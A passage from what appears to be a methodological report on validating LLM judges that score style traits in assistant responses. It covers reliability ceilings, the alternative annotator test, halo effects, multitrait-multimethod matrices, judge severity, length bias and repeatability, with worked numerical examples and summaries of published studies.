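| C | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| D | 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 |

The correlation between the judge's scores and the experts' is 0 for warmth and 0 for dismissiveness. For warmth, the judge's average is 4.5 whether the experts gave a 4 or a 5. The correlation over all eight pairs of scores is 0.90 because the judge and the experts both give high scores for warmth and low scores for dismissiveness. It reflects only this difference between the traits, which anyone could have guessed without reading the responses, since assistants are usually warm and seldom dismissive.

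The ICC and kappa have the same problem, since they also rise when the judge gets the difference between the traits right. A researcher who wants one overall figure can average the correlations of the separate traits, or subtract each trait's average from both sets of scores before pooling them. Both methods give 0 here. The overall figure should still be reported alongside the results for each trait.

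### The reliability ceiling

Even a perfect judge would not correlate at 1 with the experts, because their ratings contain noise. We can work out the highest correlation such a judge could reach.

Let x be the expert mean for a response. It consists of T, the mean that an unlimited number of similar experts would give, and some noise. Let y be the judge's score, which consists of J, its average over unlimited repeats, and some variation from run to run. If the two kinds of noise are unrelated to each other and to T and J, they add nothing to the covariance of x and y, which therefore equals the covariance of T and J. They do add to the variances. The reliability of the expert mean, ρx, is the variance of T divided by the variance of x, and ρy is the same for the judge. So

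r(x, y) = cov(T, J) / √[var(x) · var(y)] = r(T, J) · √(ρx · ρy)

Since r(T, J) can't exceed 1, the highest correlation to expect is √(ρx · ρy), the reliability ceiling. Dividing the observed correlation by this ceiling corrects for unreliability and gives an estimate of r(T, J).

If a single expert has a reliability of 0.40, the mean of three has 0.67 by the Spearman–Brown formula. If the judge's repeatability is 0.95, the ceiling on its correlation with that mean is √(0.67 × 0.95) = 0.80. Correcting an observed correlation of 0.60 for both sources of noise gives 0.60/0.80 = 0.75. Correcting only for the experts' noise, which gives 0.60/√0.67 = 0.73, usually makes more sense because the judge's own variation will still be there when researchers use its scores.

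The correction can easily produce a figure that is too high. One mistake is to use the reliability of a single expert when the standard is the mean of three experts' ratings, which in the example would give 0.60/√0.40 = 0.95. The reliability is also only an estimate. If it could plausibly be anywhere from 0.45 to 0.80, the corrected correlation could be anywhere from 0.89 down to 0.67, even without counting the uncertainty in the 0.60.

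The assumption of unrelated noise can also fail. If each expert is swayed by length when reading some responses carelessly, and the judge also rewards length, these errors raise the observed correlation. The correction then magnifies this increase as if it were true agreement. It also cannot remove a mistake that all the experts make, because that mistake is part of T. A validation should therefore report the uncorrected correlation first and give the reliability used for any correction.

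### A fair comparison with a person

Researchers often want to know whether the judge does as well as another expert would, and the answer depends heavily on what they compare. The table gives an example with three experts, a single-rating reliability of 0.40, and a judge whose scores correlate at 0.60 with the experts' mean rating.

| Comparison | Expected correlation |
|---|---|
| One expert with another expert | 0.40 |
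| One expert with the mean of all three, including that expert | 0.77 |
| One expert with the mean of the other two | 0.48 |
| The judge with the mean of two experts | 0.56 |

The last two rows give the fair comparison, because they compare both the expert and the judge with the same mean of two people's ratings. Comparing the judge's 0.60 with the first row favors the judge, as in Kumar and colleagues' comparison, while comparing it with the second row favors the experts, because each expert is partly compared with their own rating.

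In practice, the researcher leaves out each expert in turn and correlates both that expert and the judge with the mean of the remaining experts. For the five responses above, this gives:

| Expert left out | Left-out expert with the other two | Judge with the same two |
|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Expert 2 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Expert 3 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| **Average** | **0.94** | **0.94** |

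On this tiny sample, the judge does as well as the average expert. In a real study, the researcher should also give an interval for the difference between the two averages, using the same resampled responses for both. A judge that matches the average expert could serve as one more panel member, but it isn't necessarily as good as the panel's mean rating. The comparison uses correlations, so it doesn't show whether the judge is more lenient than the experts.

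### The alternative annotator test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) turns the same idea into a test with a yes-or-no answer. The test works with numerical trait scores and needs at least three human raters and between 50 and 100 responses.

1. Leave out one expert. For each response, compute the judge's distance from the remaining experts, which is the square root of the average squared difference between its score and theirs. Do the same for the expert left out.
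2. Find the share of responses on which the judge is at least as close as the expert, and the share on which the expert is at least as close as the judge. Ties count for both.
3. Use a one-sided paired t-test to check whether the judge's share is significantly larger than the expert's share minus an allowance, ε. The allowance reflects the fact that a judge is cheaper than an expert. With fewer than 30 responses, a test that does not assume a bell curve, such as Wilcoxon's, should replace the t-test.
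4. Repeat this for every expert, and adjust the p-values for the number of tests with the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, which allows for tests that depend on each other.
5. Compute the winning rate, the share of experts for whom the test is still significant. The judge passes if the rate is at least 0.5.

Suppose we leave Expert 3 out of the running example. On response D, Experts 1 and 2 gave 4 and 5. The judge gave 5, so its distance from them is √[(1² + 0²)/2] = 0.71. Expert 3 gave 3, so the expert's distance is √[(1² + 2²)/2] = 1.58, and the judge is closer. The other four responses are ties, which count for both, so the judge's share is 5/5 and the expert's is 4/5.

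With 100 responses, suppose the judge's share is 0.70 and the expert's is 0.65. The difference, expert minus judge, is −0.05, and its standard deviation across responses is 0.81. If the allowance ε is 0.2, then t = (−0.05 − 0.2)/(0.81/√100) = −3.1 and p is about 0.001. If ε is 0, t is only −0.6 and p is about 0.27. The judge can pass or fail on the same data depending on ε, so the researcher should fix ε in advance.

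The adjustment in step 4 is fairly strict. With three experts, all three tests count if the largest p-value is at most 0.027. Otherwise, two tests count if the middle p-value is at most 0.018, and two is the minimum needed to pass.

Calderon and colleagues compare judges by the average advantage probability, which is the judge's share averaged over the experts. It is easier to interpret than a kappa because it is the probability that the judge does at least as well as a randomly chosen expert. They tried six models on ten datasets, and on nine of them at least one model passed with some prompt. Giving the models examples generally helped, but asking them to reason step by step did not.

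A pass means little if the experts barely agree. Suppose three experts picked ratings from 1 to 5 at random. A judge that always answered 3 would be at least as close to the other two experts as the left-out expert on 86% of responses, while the left-out expert would be at least as close as the judge on only 46%. The judge would pass easily without reading the responses. The test should therefore be run on each trait separately, and only on traits where the experts have shown reasonable agreement.

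The test's three inventors have since helped develop a successor that no longer requires the same people to rate every response (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026, *AltRA-Test*). The new method repeatedly samples responses and a few human ratings of each, replaces one rating per response with the judge's, and computes Krippendorff's alpha with and without the replacement. The judge passes if, in about 95% of the samples, the replacement increases disagreement (1 − alpha) by less than 10%. For example, if the human alpha is 0.60, the alpha with the judge's ratings must stay above 0.56.

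In simulations where the better rater was known, this test made more correct decisions than the original. About 100 items were often enough. On 20 real datasets, judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset, rising to 95 with the best prompt for each. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2.

### Five style traits in 25 models

Contreras compared judges with people on the five style traits. Each of the 25 models had answered 20 prompts five times, giving the 2,500 responses. Four prompts targeted each trait. In one deference prompt, a user plans to boil an expensive steak for 20 minutes and asks for thoughts. In one guardedness prompt, a user asks for a realistic thriller scene in which a character gets a fake driving licence. People and judges rated every response they saw on all five traits, using the same five statements and a scale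 from 1 to 5.

The 151 raters were members of the public rather than experts, recruited through the online platform Prolific. They gave 906 ratings of the 300 sampled responses, about three for each. The judges were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. No judge rated its own developer's models, so the final judge score was the median of three scores or, when one judge was excluded, the mean of two.

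| Trait | People with people (ICC) | Judge with judge (ICC) | Judges with people, single responses (ICC) | Judges with people, model averages (Pearson) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardedness | 0.43 | 0.82 | 0.51 | 0.78 |
| Verbosity | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| Boldness | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.16 | 0.57 |
| Deference | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.38 |

For single responses, the Pearson correlations between judges and people ranged from 0.14 for deference to 0.60 for guardedness.

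The first two columns can't be compared directly, because the human ICCs describe the average of about three ratings and the judges' ICCs describe a single judge. By the Spearman–Brown formula, a single person's ratings have a reliability of only about 0.07 for responsiveness and 0.20 for guardedness. The judges agreed with each other far more than the people did, though this could be partly because they make the same mistakes. Even so, the average correlation between judges fell short of Contreras's target of 0.65 on responsiveness, boldness and deference.

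Comparing the judges' correlations with the reliability ceiling helps separate their errors from noise in the human ratings. For guardedness, the human reliability of 0.43 limits the correlation to about √0.43 = 0.66, and the judges reached 0.60. Noise in the human ratings could therefore explain most of the gap between 0.60 and a perfect correlation. For deference, the ceiling is √0.20 = 0.45, but the judges reached only 0.14, so that noise can't explain the whole gap.

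Responsiveness shows how unreliable such reasoning is. Its ceiling is √0.18 = 0.42, and the ICC between judges and people is also 0.42, which would make the judges perfect. The estimate of 0.18 is probably too low, because each person rated six responses, so every response had a different set of raters.

#### Why the averages agree better

The correlations are higher for whole models because averaging cancels errors on single responses. Suppose real differences between models make up 10% of the variance in single human ratings and the rest behaves like independent noise. One rating then has a reliability of 0.10 as a measure of the model, but the average of 12 ratings has a reliability of 1.2/2.1 = 0.57.

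A high correlation between model averages means that the judge can identify which models are more guarded, but it may still be wrong about many single responses. This correlation is also much less certain than the one across single responses, because its sample size is the number of models. With 25 models, a correlation of 0.78 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.56 to 0.90, and one of 0.38 has an interval from just below 0 to 0.67. The true uncertainty is larger because models from the same developer resemble each other.

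The 0.78 also depends on which responses went into the averages. People and judges rated the same 300 responses, so if a model happened to give a few unusually cautious answers in that set, both would have rated it as more guarded. When Contreras used the judges' scores for all 2,500 responses instead, the correlation for guardedness fell to 0.63. The human averages for each model had a reliability of 0.62, and correcting for this raises the 0.78 to 0.99 and the 0.63 to 0.80. The 0.80 is more believable, because the correction assumes that errors in the human averages are independent of errors in the judges' averages, and some of those errors are shared when both come from the same responses.

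Results from only a few models are weaker still. Han and colleagues compared the judge's average scores for five models with those of their raters. The Spearman correlation was 0.60, which is not statistically significant with five models, and the judge's averages were 0.91 points too high on a 1-to-5 scale. The judge's "coherence" score had one of the best correlations with the human ratings when averaged by model. But the judge gave the top coherence score to 59 of the 60 responses that people had rated, so the score is almost no help in telling individual responses apart.

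#### Guardedness and deference

Readers can often point to evidence that an assistant is guarded, such as declining part of the request or answering a different, safer question. Deference is harder to see. The statement asked whether the assistant "deferred to the user rather than offering its own judgment", but many of the prompts contained nothing to defer to. A user who asks when the Roman Empire fell, for example, has expressed no opinion, so a rater must decide what the statement could mean there. People and judges may well have decided differently. Contreras suggests that the judges themselves apply different conversational norms.

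The low agreement probably comes as much from the measurement as from the judges. Agreement might be better if trained experts rated responses to prompts in which the user takes a position. Such ratings might also show that the judges really are poor at recognising deference, but these data aren't enough to tell.

A judge's scores can also correlate moderately with the experts' ratings when the judge is relying on a simple feature such as length. The verbosity statement was about whether the assistant gave more information than the user had requested, which is not quite the same as length. The judges' average scores for the models correlated at 0.87 with word count, compared with 0.44 for the human ratings.

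#### When judges agree with self-reports

For responsiveness, the models' self-reports in Contreras's questionnaire correlated at 0.53 with the judges' scores but at only 0.18 with the human ratings. The judges' scores and the human ratings correlated at 0.59.

If the self-reports, the judges and people were all measuring the same single trait with independent errors, the correlation between self-reports and people's ratings should be at least the product of the other two correlations, 0.53 × 0.59, or about 0.31, but it was 0.18. One explanation is that the judges' ratings and the self-reports both reflect an idea of a good assistant that ordinary readers don't fully share. Length, formatting and exclamation marks don't explain the correlation between judges and self-reports, which remained after Contreras controlled for them.

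The evidence is suggestive at best, because with 25 models the shortfall could be chance. A direct test of whether self-reports follow LLM judges more closely than they follow human ratings gave p = 0.04, uncorrected for the choice among five traits. Whatever the explanation, a researcher who checked the questionnaire only against LLM judges would have concluded that it measures responsiveness fairly well, and the human ratings give little support for that.

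### Ten traits of students' behaviour

*Principal Trait Analysis* reports results for ten traits, but these traits describe how students use an AI tutor, not how a model writes. Two experienced computer science tutors each rated ten sessions from 1 to 5. The judge was Qwen3-4B, a small open model. In the table, kappa uses linear weights, errors are average distances in points, and the last column is the judge's average rating minus the tutors'.

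| Trait | Kappa between tutors | Error between tutors | Error between judge and tutors | Judge's leniency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeks conceptual clarification | 0.71 | 0.50 | 1.15 | +0.85 |
| Gives specific evidence of errors | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.85 | +0.75 |
| Provides code as context | 0.49 | 0.70 | 1.15 | +0.85 |
| Is after a code solution | 0.48 | 1.00 | 1.40 | +0.60 |
| Asks narrow questions | 0.48 | 1.00 | 1.10 | +0.40 |
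| Seeks concrete understanding | 0.41 | 0.90 | 1.45 | +1.25 |
| Uses evidence from running code | 0.41 | 0.90 | 1.35 | +0.95 |
| Gives context with requests for help | 0.23 | 1.10 | 0.95 | +0.55 |
| Elaborates on questions | 0.19 | 1.10 | 1.05 | +0.35 |
| Gives task-specific material | −0.02 | 1.70 | 1.05 | +0.05 |

The judge was more lenient than the tutors on every trait. On seven of the ten traits, its ratings also differed from the tutors' ratings more than the tutors' ratings differed from each other. The judge failed most clearly on conceptual clarification, where the tutors agreed well but its ratings differed from theirs by more than a point on average.

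The last row doesn't show that the judge is accurate, because nobody knows what the right scores were. The tutors were 1.7 points apart on average and agreed no better than chance. The judge showed almost no leniency and a smaller error than the tutors had between themselves, but any judge whose scores fell somewhere between theirs would look accurate.

With only ten sessions per trait, all these figures are rough. The study also pools all 100 pairs of sessions and traits, which gives a Spearman correlation of 0.62 between the two tutors, and of 0.35 and 0.60 between the judge and each tutor. These pooled figures probably overstate how well the judge agrees with the tutors on individual traits, because rating common traits higher than rare ones is enough to raise them.

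### What an imperfect judge is still good for

A judge that is too lenient or too noisy to replace experts can still make their ratings go further. Arawjo offers a free software package, evalstats, that uses a set of human ratings to correct conclusions drawn from judge scores. It applies a method called prediction-powered inference. In its simplest form, for an average score:

corrected average = judge's average on all responses + (expert average − judge's average on the rated responses)

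Suppose a judge scores 1,000 responses for warmth, with an average of 3.9. Experts rate a random 50 of them and average 3.5, while the judge averages 3.8 on the same 50. The judge's scores on those 50 are 0.3 points too high on average, so the corrected average for all 1,000 is 3.9 − 0.3 = 3.6. The package also gives the judge less weight if it predicts the human ratings badly, and widens the interval because the correction is estimated from only 50 responses.

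The gain over using the experts alone depends on r², the squared correlation between judge and expert ratings. With n expert-rated responses out of N in total, the result is about as precise as one from this many expert ratings:

n(effective) = n / [1 − r²(1 − n/N)]

For 50 rated responses out of 1,000, the formula gives:

| r | r² | Effective number of expert-rated responses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 0.02 | 51 |
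| 0.45 | 0.20 | 62 |
| 0.63 | 0.40 | 81 |
| 0.77 | 0.60 | 116 |
| 0.90 | 0.81 | 217 |

Arawjo recommends aiming for an r² of at least 0.4 and advises against using a judge with an r² below 0.2, where the gain in simulations could be as small as 6%. A judge with Contreras's correlation for deference, 0.14, would add the equivalent of one expert rating to the 50. The r in the formula is the uncorrected correlation with the experts' actual ratings. Correcting it for unreliability would overstate the gain.

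The correction is necessary even when the judge agrees well with people. Arawjo had six judge models score 860 student essays on four topics. The average of the six agreed with human raters at a weighted kappa of 0.66, which many researchers would accept. The judge scores differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002), but the scores trained raters gave the same 860 essays did not (p = 0.47). The judges had slightly overrated the essays on one topic and underrated those on another. With 30 human-rated essays per topic, the corrected test gave p = 0.31.

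In simulations with five-point scales, the risk of such false findings was highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90. This is because small differences are easier to detect when a judge has little random noise, including differences caused by the judge's own bias. Steering experiments face this risk if the steering also makes responses longer and the judge rewards length.

The method requires the responses the experts rate to be a random sample from each group under comparison, so a set chosen for its variety of scores, like Contreras's 300, does not qualify. The sample should contain at least 30 responses per group, and the package does not run with fewer than 15. Nobody may use those responses to improve the judge's prompt. Each trait needs its own correction, since a judge can be lenient on one trait and strict on another. The correction applies only to averages and comparisons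 between groups. If the judge gives a response a 5 for warmth, the method can't show whether that response deserved a 4.

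## Checking that the score reflects the named trait

A judge can correlate with the experts on every trait while scoring only one thing, such as how warm or how good a response is overall. Suppose the experts rate k traits, and their ratings of any two traits correlate at ρ. The judge forms a single impression, equal to the average of the experts' ratings after converting each trait to the same spread, and gives that impression as its score for every trait. Its correlation with the experts on each trait is then

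r = √{ [1 + (k − 1)ρ] / k }

For two unrelated traits, this correlation is √0.5, or 0.71. For ten traits that correlate at 0.3, it is √0.37, or 0.61, about as high as the 0.60 that Contreras's judges reached on guardedness, their best trait. A researcher who saw ten correlations of 0.61 might therefore think a judge was working well even though it couldn't tell warmth from extraversion.

Psychologists use the term "halo" for an overall impression that influences ratings of distinct traits. E. L. Thorndike noticed it in 1920, when ratings of teachers' intelligence and voice quality had an implausibly high correlation of 0.63. LLM judges produce similar patterns. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) applied factor analysis to GPT-4o's judgements and found that the scores for correctness, completeness and style mostly reflected one common factor, with loadings of 0.81, 0.84 and 0.81. But correlated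 scores don't prove halo, because correct answers may actually be more complete and better written. Separating the two explanations requires a second method of measuring the same traits.

### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) proposed measuring several traits by several methods and putting all the correlations in one table. Here, the methods are rating by experts and rating by the LLM judge. The numbers in this example are invented, and those in brackets are reliabilities.

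| | Experts, extraversion | Experts, openness | Judge, extraversion | Judge, openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, extraversion | (0.80) | | | |
| Experts, openness | 0.25 | (0.78) | | |
| Judge, extraversion | **0.65** | 0.20 | (0.95) | |
| Judge, openness | 0.18 | **0.60** | 0.30 | (0.94) |

Campbell and Fiske set four criteria:

1. The judge and the experts must correlate clearly above zero on the same trait. Here they correlate at 0.65 and 0.60.
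2. Those values must be higher than the correlations between the judge and the experts on different traits, which are 0.20 and 0.18.
3. They must also be higher than the correlations between different traits scored by the same method. The judge's extraversion scores correlate at 0.65 with the experts' extraversion scores and at only 0.30 with its own openness scores.
4. The traits should be related in the same pattern whoever scores them. Checking this takes at least three traits, because two traits have only one correlation between them.

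This judge passes the first three. The next one fails.

| | Experts, extraversion | Experts, openness | Judge, extraversion | Judge, openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, extraversion | (0.80) | | | |
| Experts, openness | 0.35 | (0.78) | | |
| Judge, extraversion | **0.55** | 0.50 | (0.95) | |
| Judge, openness | 0.52 | **0.53** | 0.90 | (0.94) |

This judge's extraversion scores correlate with the experts' openness ratings almost as strongly as with their extraversion ratings, and sampling error could easily account for the difference. Its extraversion and openness scores correlate with each other at 0.90, nearly as high as their reliabilities allow, so it is practically giving the same score twice. Judged by the 0.55 and 0.53 alone, it would look only a little worse than the first judge.

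A good judge can fail the third criterion because noise in the experts' ratings lowers its correlations with them but not the correlations among its own scores. Suppose the judge would correlate at 0.75 with the experts if neither's ratings had any noise, and that reliability is 0.40 for the experts and 0.95 for the judge. The observed correlation is then 0.75 × √(0.40 × 0.95), or 0.46. If outgoing responses in the sample are in fact more imaginative, the judge's scores for the two traits might correlate at 0.50, which is above 0.46, so the judge would fail. Correcting both figures for unreliability gives 0.75 with the experts and 0.53 between the two traits, so the judge passes.

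Human ratings often fail the third criterion too. Campbell and Fiske reanalysed a 1934 study in which schoolchildren rated each other's courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive. The ratings of different traits correlated with each other at 0.63 to 0.78, but the ratings of each trait correlated at only 0.10 to 0.16 with a word-association test of that trait.

With ten traits, each of the ten same-trait correlations should exceed 36 others. Some of these 360 comparisons will fail by chance, so it is more sensible to report the share that pass. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports this share for six narrow personality traits of simulated characters, measured by a questionnaire, multiple-choice scenarios and judge-scored free answers. For 75 public figures and fictional characters, the judge's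 scores had an average correlation of 0.71 with the questionnaire, yet only 68% of the comparisons passed. All three measures came from the same model, so even some of the passes may reflect that model's tendencies.

The matrix works best if the sample includes responses that are high in one trait but low in another. For extraversion and openness, it should include some responses that are outgoing but conventional and others that are withdrawn but imaginative.

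### Responses on which the traits diverge

Such responses also allow a direct test for halo. Li and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text*, split texts into those whose human score on one dimension was close to their scores on the others and those whose score was far from them. They split the texts separately at each value of the human score, so both groups had a similar spread of human scores. A judge that scores each dimension independently should correlate equally well with human scores in both groups.

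The study tested ten models on summaries, conversations and stories. Every model had some dimensions where its correlation with human scores differed significantly between texts with unusual human scores and other texts, and in each of these cases it did worse on the texts with unusual scores. The average gap in correlation was between 0.12 and 0.22, depending on the model and the prompting method, although chance accounts for some of it because the measure ignores the direction of the difference. Annotators agreed about equally well on both groups of texts, which suggests that the unusual scores don't contain more human error.

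Li and Chaturvedi found that telling the judge to ignore the other dimensions hardly changed the average gap for any of the three models on which they tried it. Deleting irrelevant remarks from the judge's written reasoning before it gave a score reduced the gap by about 0.02.

### The essay-rater audit

Whether judges show more halo than people is harder to establish. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, fixed the hypotheses and analysis in advance and then had 12 judges score 2,377 essays. Of these, 977 were Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, and 1,400 were English essays from a public data set called ASAP. The judges scored every essay three times. (One judge became unavailable before the English essays.)

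Good writers tend to do well on every criterion, so Sunkavalli first removed differences in essay quality with a many-facet Rasch model:

ln(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = essay quality − judge severity − criterion difficulty − run effect − τₖ

Pₖ is the probability of score category k, and τₖ is the threshold between that category and the one below. The model predicts a score for each essay, judge and criterion. The residual is the actual score minus the predicted score, and a judge's halo is the average correlation between its residuals on different criteria. If the model predicts that a judge will give an essay 120 for both grammar and argument, and the judge gives 160 for both, both residuals are positive. A judge whose residuals on different criteria often go in the same direction has a high halo value.

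| Comparison | Judges | Human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Judges on ENEM criteria, people on ASAP traits | 0.15 to 0.49, mean 0.26 | Set 7: 0.00 to 0.07; set 8: 0.26 |
| Both on the traits of ASAP set 7 | 0.07 to 0.36, median 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Both on the traits of ASAP set 8 | 0.27 to 0.58, median 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

When Sunkavalli collected judge scores on the same traits as the human ratings, the judges had less halo than people, and no judge had more halo than the more halo-prone of the two human raters on either set. The planned comparison, in the first row, had suggested the opposite, but in that comparison the judges and people had scored different essays on different criteria.

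The new analysis also fitted one model to the judges and people together. This probably explains much of the reversal, since the human values rose sharply although the human ratings were the same. In a model fitted to two people, much of their overall impression of an essay counts as its quality and is removed from the residuals. With 11 judges added, "quality" mostly means what the judges agree on, so where the human impression differs, the difference stays in the residuals. Likewise, any halo that all the judges share would count as quality, so the second comparison may make them look better than they are. Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved.

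The remedy, scoring each criterion in a separate call, is better supported than the comparison. It reduced the median halo of six cheaper judges from 0.31 to 0.16, and halo fell for five of the six. Li and Chaturvedi's judges mostly scored one dimension at a time already and still showed gaps, so separate calls don't eliminate halo.

#### Severity

The audit's clearest finding was that the judges differed widely in severity. On ENEM's scale from 0 to 1,000, Llama 3.3 70B scored 30 points above the human reference on average and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 189 points below it. Yet their correlations with the human scores were almost the same, at 0.50 and 0.53. On the English essays, the most lenient and most severe judges were 15% to 33% of the scale apart, while the two trained raters differed by at most 1%. A range over 11 judges is bound to be wider than a gap between two people, but the standard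 deviation of severity was still 8 to 15 times as large among the judges as between the raters.

Severity also depended on the wording of the rubric. Paraphrasing the rubric barely changed the judges' order of severity in Portuguese (Kendall's τ, a rank correlation, was 0.89) but changed it more in English (0.56). On two of the four English essay sets, the judges were relatively lenient toward weak essays and severe toward strong ones, so subtracting a constant would not correct their scores.

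A trait judge can distort a whole profile if it scores some traits more severely than others. If it is lenient on warmth and severe on boldness, an assistant will score higher on warmth than on boldness even if experts would rate the two equally.

### Checks for surface cues

A judge may separate the traits from each other and still rely on a cue such as length or formatting. One check is the partial correlation, which estimates how well the judge and the experts would agree among responses of the same length. With x for the expert means, y for the judge's scores and z for length:

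r(xy·z) = [r(xy) − r(xz) · r(yz)] / √{ [1 − r(xz)²] · [1 − r(yz)²] }

*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) is a tutorial on using models to rate how appropriately language learners phrase requests. In its simulated data set, length correlated at 0.38 with the human scores and 0.56 with the judges' scores. If the judge and the experts correlated at 0.70, the partial correlation controlling for length would be 0.64, so length would explain little of their agreement. If they correlated at 0.30, the partial correlation would be 0.11, and length would explain most of their agreement. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) also bootstraps an interval for the difference between the raw and partial correlations. The same formula works for formatting, with the number of bullet points or exclamation marks as z.

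Controlling for length can remove part of the trait, however, because outgoing people may really say more. Testing whether the judge rewards length more than the experts do is often more useful. Contreras's judges did so on verbosity, where their average scores had a 0.87 correlation with word count. The tutorial tests for this bias by regressing the difference between judge and human scores on length. Each standard deviation of length, about ten words, added 0.23 points to the difference. The bias was built into the simulation, but the tutorial's earlier checks of reliability and agreement did not detect it. A judge that uses more of the scale than the experts can also produce a positive slope, so the regression is worth repeating after giving both sets of scores the same spread.

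Neither check shows what causes a correlation with length. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), judges' sycophancy scores had a correlation of 0.55 with reply length when users claimed authority. The correlation was −0.16 when users wanted their egos flattered, because the most sycophantic replies were short and effusive. In the first case, the judges may have given replies higher scores for being longer, or being sycophantic may have taken more words.

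#### Edited pairs

Editing responses can show whether the score reflects the named trait. The assistant in the first example of this report planned to "get talking to the stallholders, because they always know what's on". Turning its answer into a bulleted list should leave the score for "outgoing" unchanged. Replacing the quoted words with "look round the stalls alone, because it's always quiet that early" keeps the length and format but should lower the score. Both edits are necessary, because a judge that gives every response a 4 would pass the bulleted-list test.

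In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) used both kinds of edit to test seven judges that assessed whether scientific claims went further than their evidence. When the cut-offs were chosen to keep the judges stable, the verdict stayed the same for 94.5% of the edits that should have made no difference, so a test using only those edits would have made the judges look excellent. But the verdict changed for only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed it. Removing a hedge changed it just 21% of the time.

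People have to confirm what each edit does. Chen and colleagues had three annotators check 478 edits, and the two kinds that lengthened the text failed because the annotators did not agree well enough on whether the meaning had stayed the same. Some of the padding, such as "as is well known", added a claim. The risk is greater with personality traits, because a chattier response may really sound more outgoing. In *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), graduate students compared 250 pairs edited for length and 250 edited for sentiment with the originals to make sure that quality had not suffered. For a trait judge, experts should rate both versions without knowing which is the original.

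*Judging the Judges* (2026) pairs original texts with both padded and truncated versions. A judge biased toward length picks the longer text in both comparisons, whereas one that responds to quality picks the original.

#### A rating that should be unrelated

An easier check is to correlate the experts' trait ratings with the judge's score for something else, such as fluency. *From Geometry to Behavior*, which steered models towards explaining things by analogy, did this with 15 members of the public rather than experts. Their analogy ratings had a Spearman correlation of 0.66 with the judge's analogy scores, about twice their correlation with its fluency scores. The study does not report the fluency correlation, but it must have been about 0.33. Some correlation with fluency could be expected because the models also wrote more fluently, by the judge's scores, when the prompt asked for an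 analogy.

The averages are less reassuring. The raters saw 30 of the 300 test concepts, while the judge's averages here cover all 300 for the same three models.

| How the model produced the text | Raters' analogy score | Judge's analogy score |
|---|---|---|
| Literal prompt | 1.32 | 2.73 |
| Literal prompt with steering | 3.16 | 3.34 |
| Prompt for an analogy | 3.80 | 4.07 |

The judge's scores were close to the raters' on texts with analogies but about 1.4 points higher on literal texts, although its rubric reserves a score of 1 for texts without any analogy. The judge scored analogy, fluency and instruction-following in a single call, so a halo effect from fluent writing could have raised its analogy scores. It may also have given credit for passing comparisons that the raters ignored. The raters did not score fluency, so half of the multitrait-multimethod matrix is missing. Filling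 it in would have required up to 1,350 more ratings.

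## Repeating the scoring: same judge, newer version, another organisation's judge

Researchers can score the same responses again with the same judge, a newer version of it, and another developer's model to see how much a result depends on chance, on the version and on the developer. They can tell whether the scores are right only by comparing them with the expert ratings.

### Repeatability

To measure repeatability, the researcher has the judge score every response at least three times, each time in a fresh conversation, and computes ICC(2,1), treating each run as a rater. The standard deviation of a response's scores across runs is also worth reporting because it is in the same units as the scores.

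In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two OpenAI models score 58 responses 50 times each for quality, on a scale from 1 to 10. The ICC was 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini. Across both judges, repeated scores of the same response had a standard deviation of about 0.60 points, so a single score has a margin of error of about ±1.2 points.

These ICCs are low partly because the responses were so similar. Yagubyan chose high-quality responses (the two sets averaged 9.3 and 9.4), and the real differences between responses had a variance of only about 0.44. If the standard deviation between responses had been 1.5, the same noise would have given an ICC of 2.25/(2.25 + 0.36) = 0.86. In *How Do Large Language Models Judge Social Attraction?* (2026), 34 models rated 12 profiles of people three times, and the average ICC was 0.965, but the profiles ranged from socially attractive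 to unattractive, with average ratings from 6.16 down to 2.93. As with expert reliability, the judge's reliability should be estimated on the kind of responses it will be used to rate.

Repeatability also depends on which quality the judge is scoring. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), two judges repeated their scores well for the coherence and consistency of summaries but very poorly for fluency. On open-ended answers, Krippendorff's alpha across three runs was between 0.27 and 0.56. A trait judge therefore needs a separate repeatability figure for each trait.

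Averages over many responses are much steadier than single scores, so a steady average is not evidence that a judge scores single responses consistently. For *ListQA* (2026), a benchmark of factual questions, a judge scored three models' answers five times each. Between 10% and 14% of the answers received a different score at least once, but no model's average moved by more than 0.0017 on a scale from 0 to 1.

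Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, can make scores more consistent. Yagubyan also had the judges choose the better of two responses many times. GPT-4.1-mini's choice differed from its majority verdict in 13.9% of runs at the default temperature of 1 and in 7.9% at 0, where its verdicts on one question split evenly. A temperature of 0 can also hide uncertainty. A judge that gives 3 and 4 about equal probability may print the same number every time, whereas several runs at a higher temperature would average about 3.5.

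Rerunning an identical prompt doesn't show how much the scores depend on its wording. When Yagubyan rephrased the prompt without changing its meaning, the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. It is therefore worth scoring a subset of responses with a paraphrased rubric too.

### What averaging runs can fix

The Spearman–Brown formula gives the repeatability of an average of several runs. The table shows the results for Yagubyan's two ICCs, along with the expected correlation with the experts for a judge whose average over unlimited runs would correlate with them at 0.70.

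| Runs averaged | Repeatability, first judge | Correlation with experts | Repeatability, second judge | Correlation with experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
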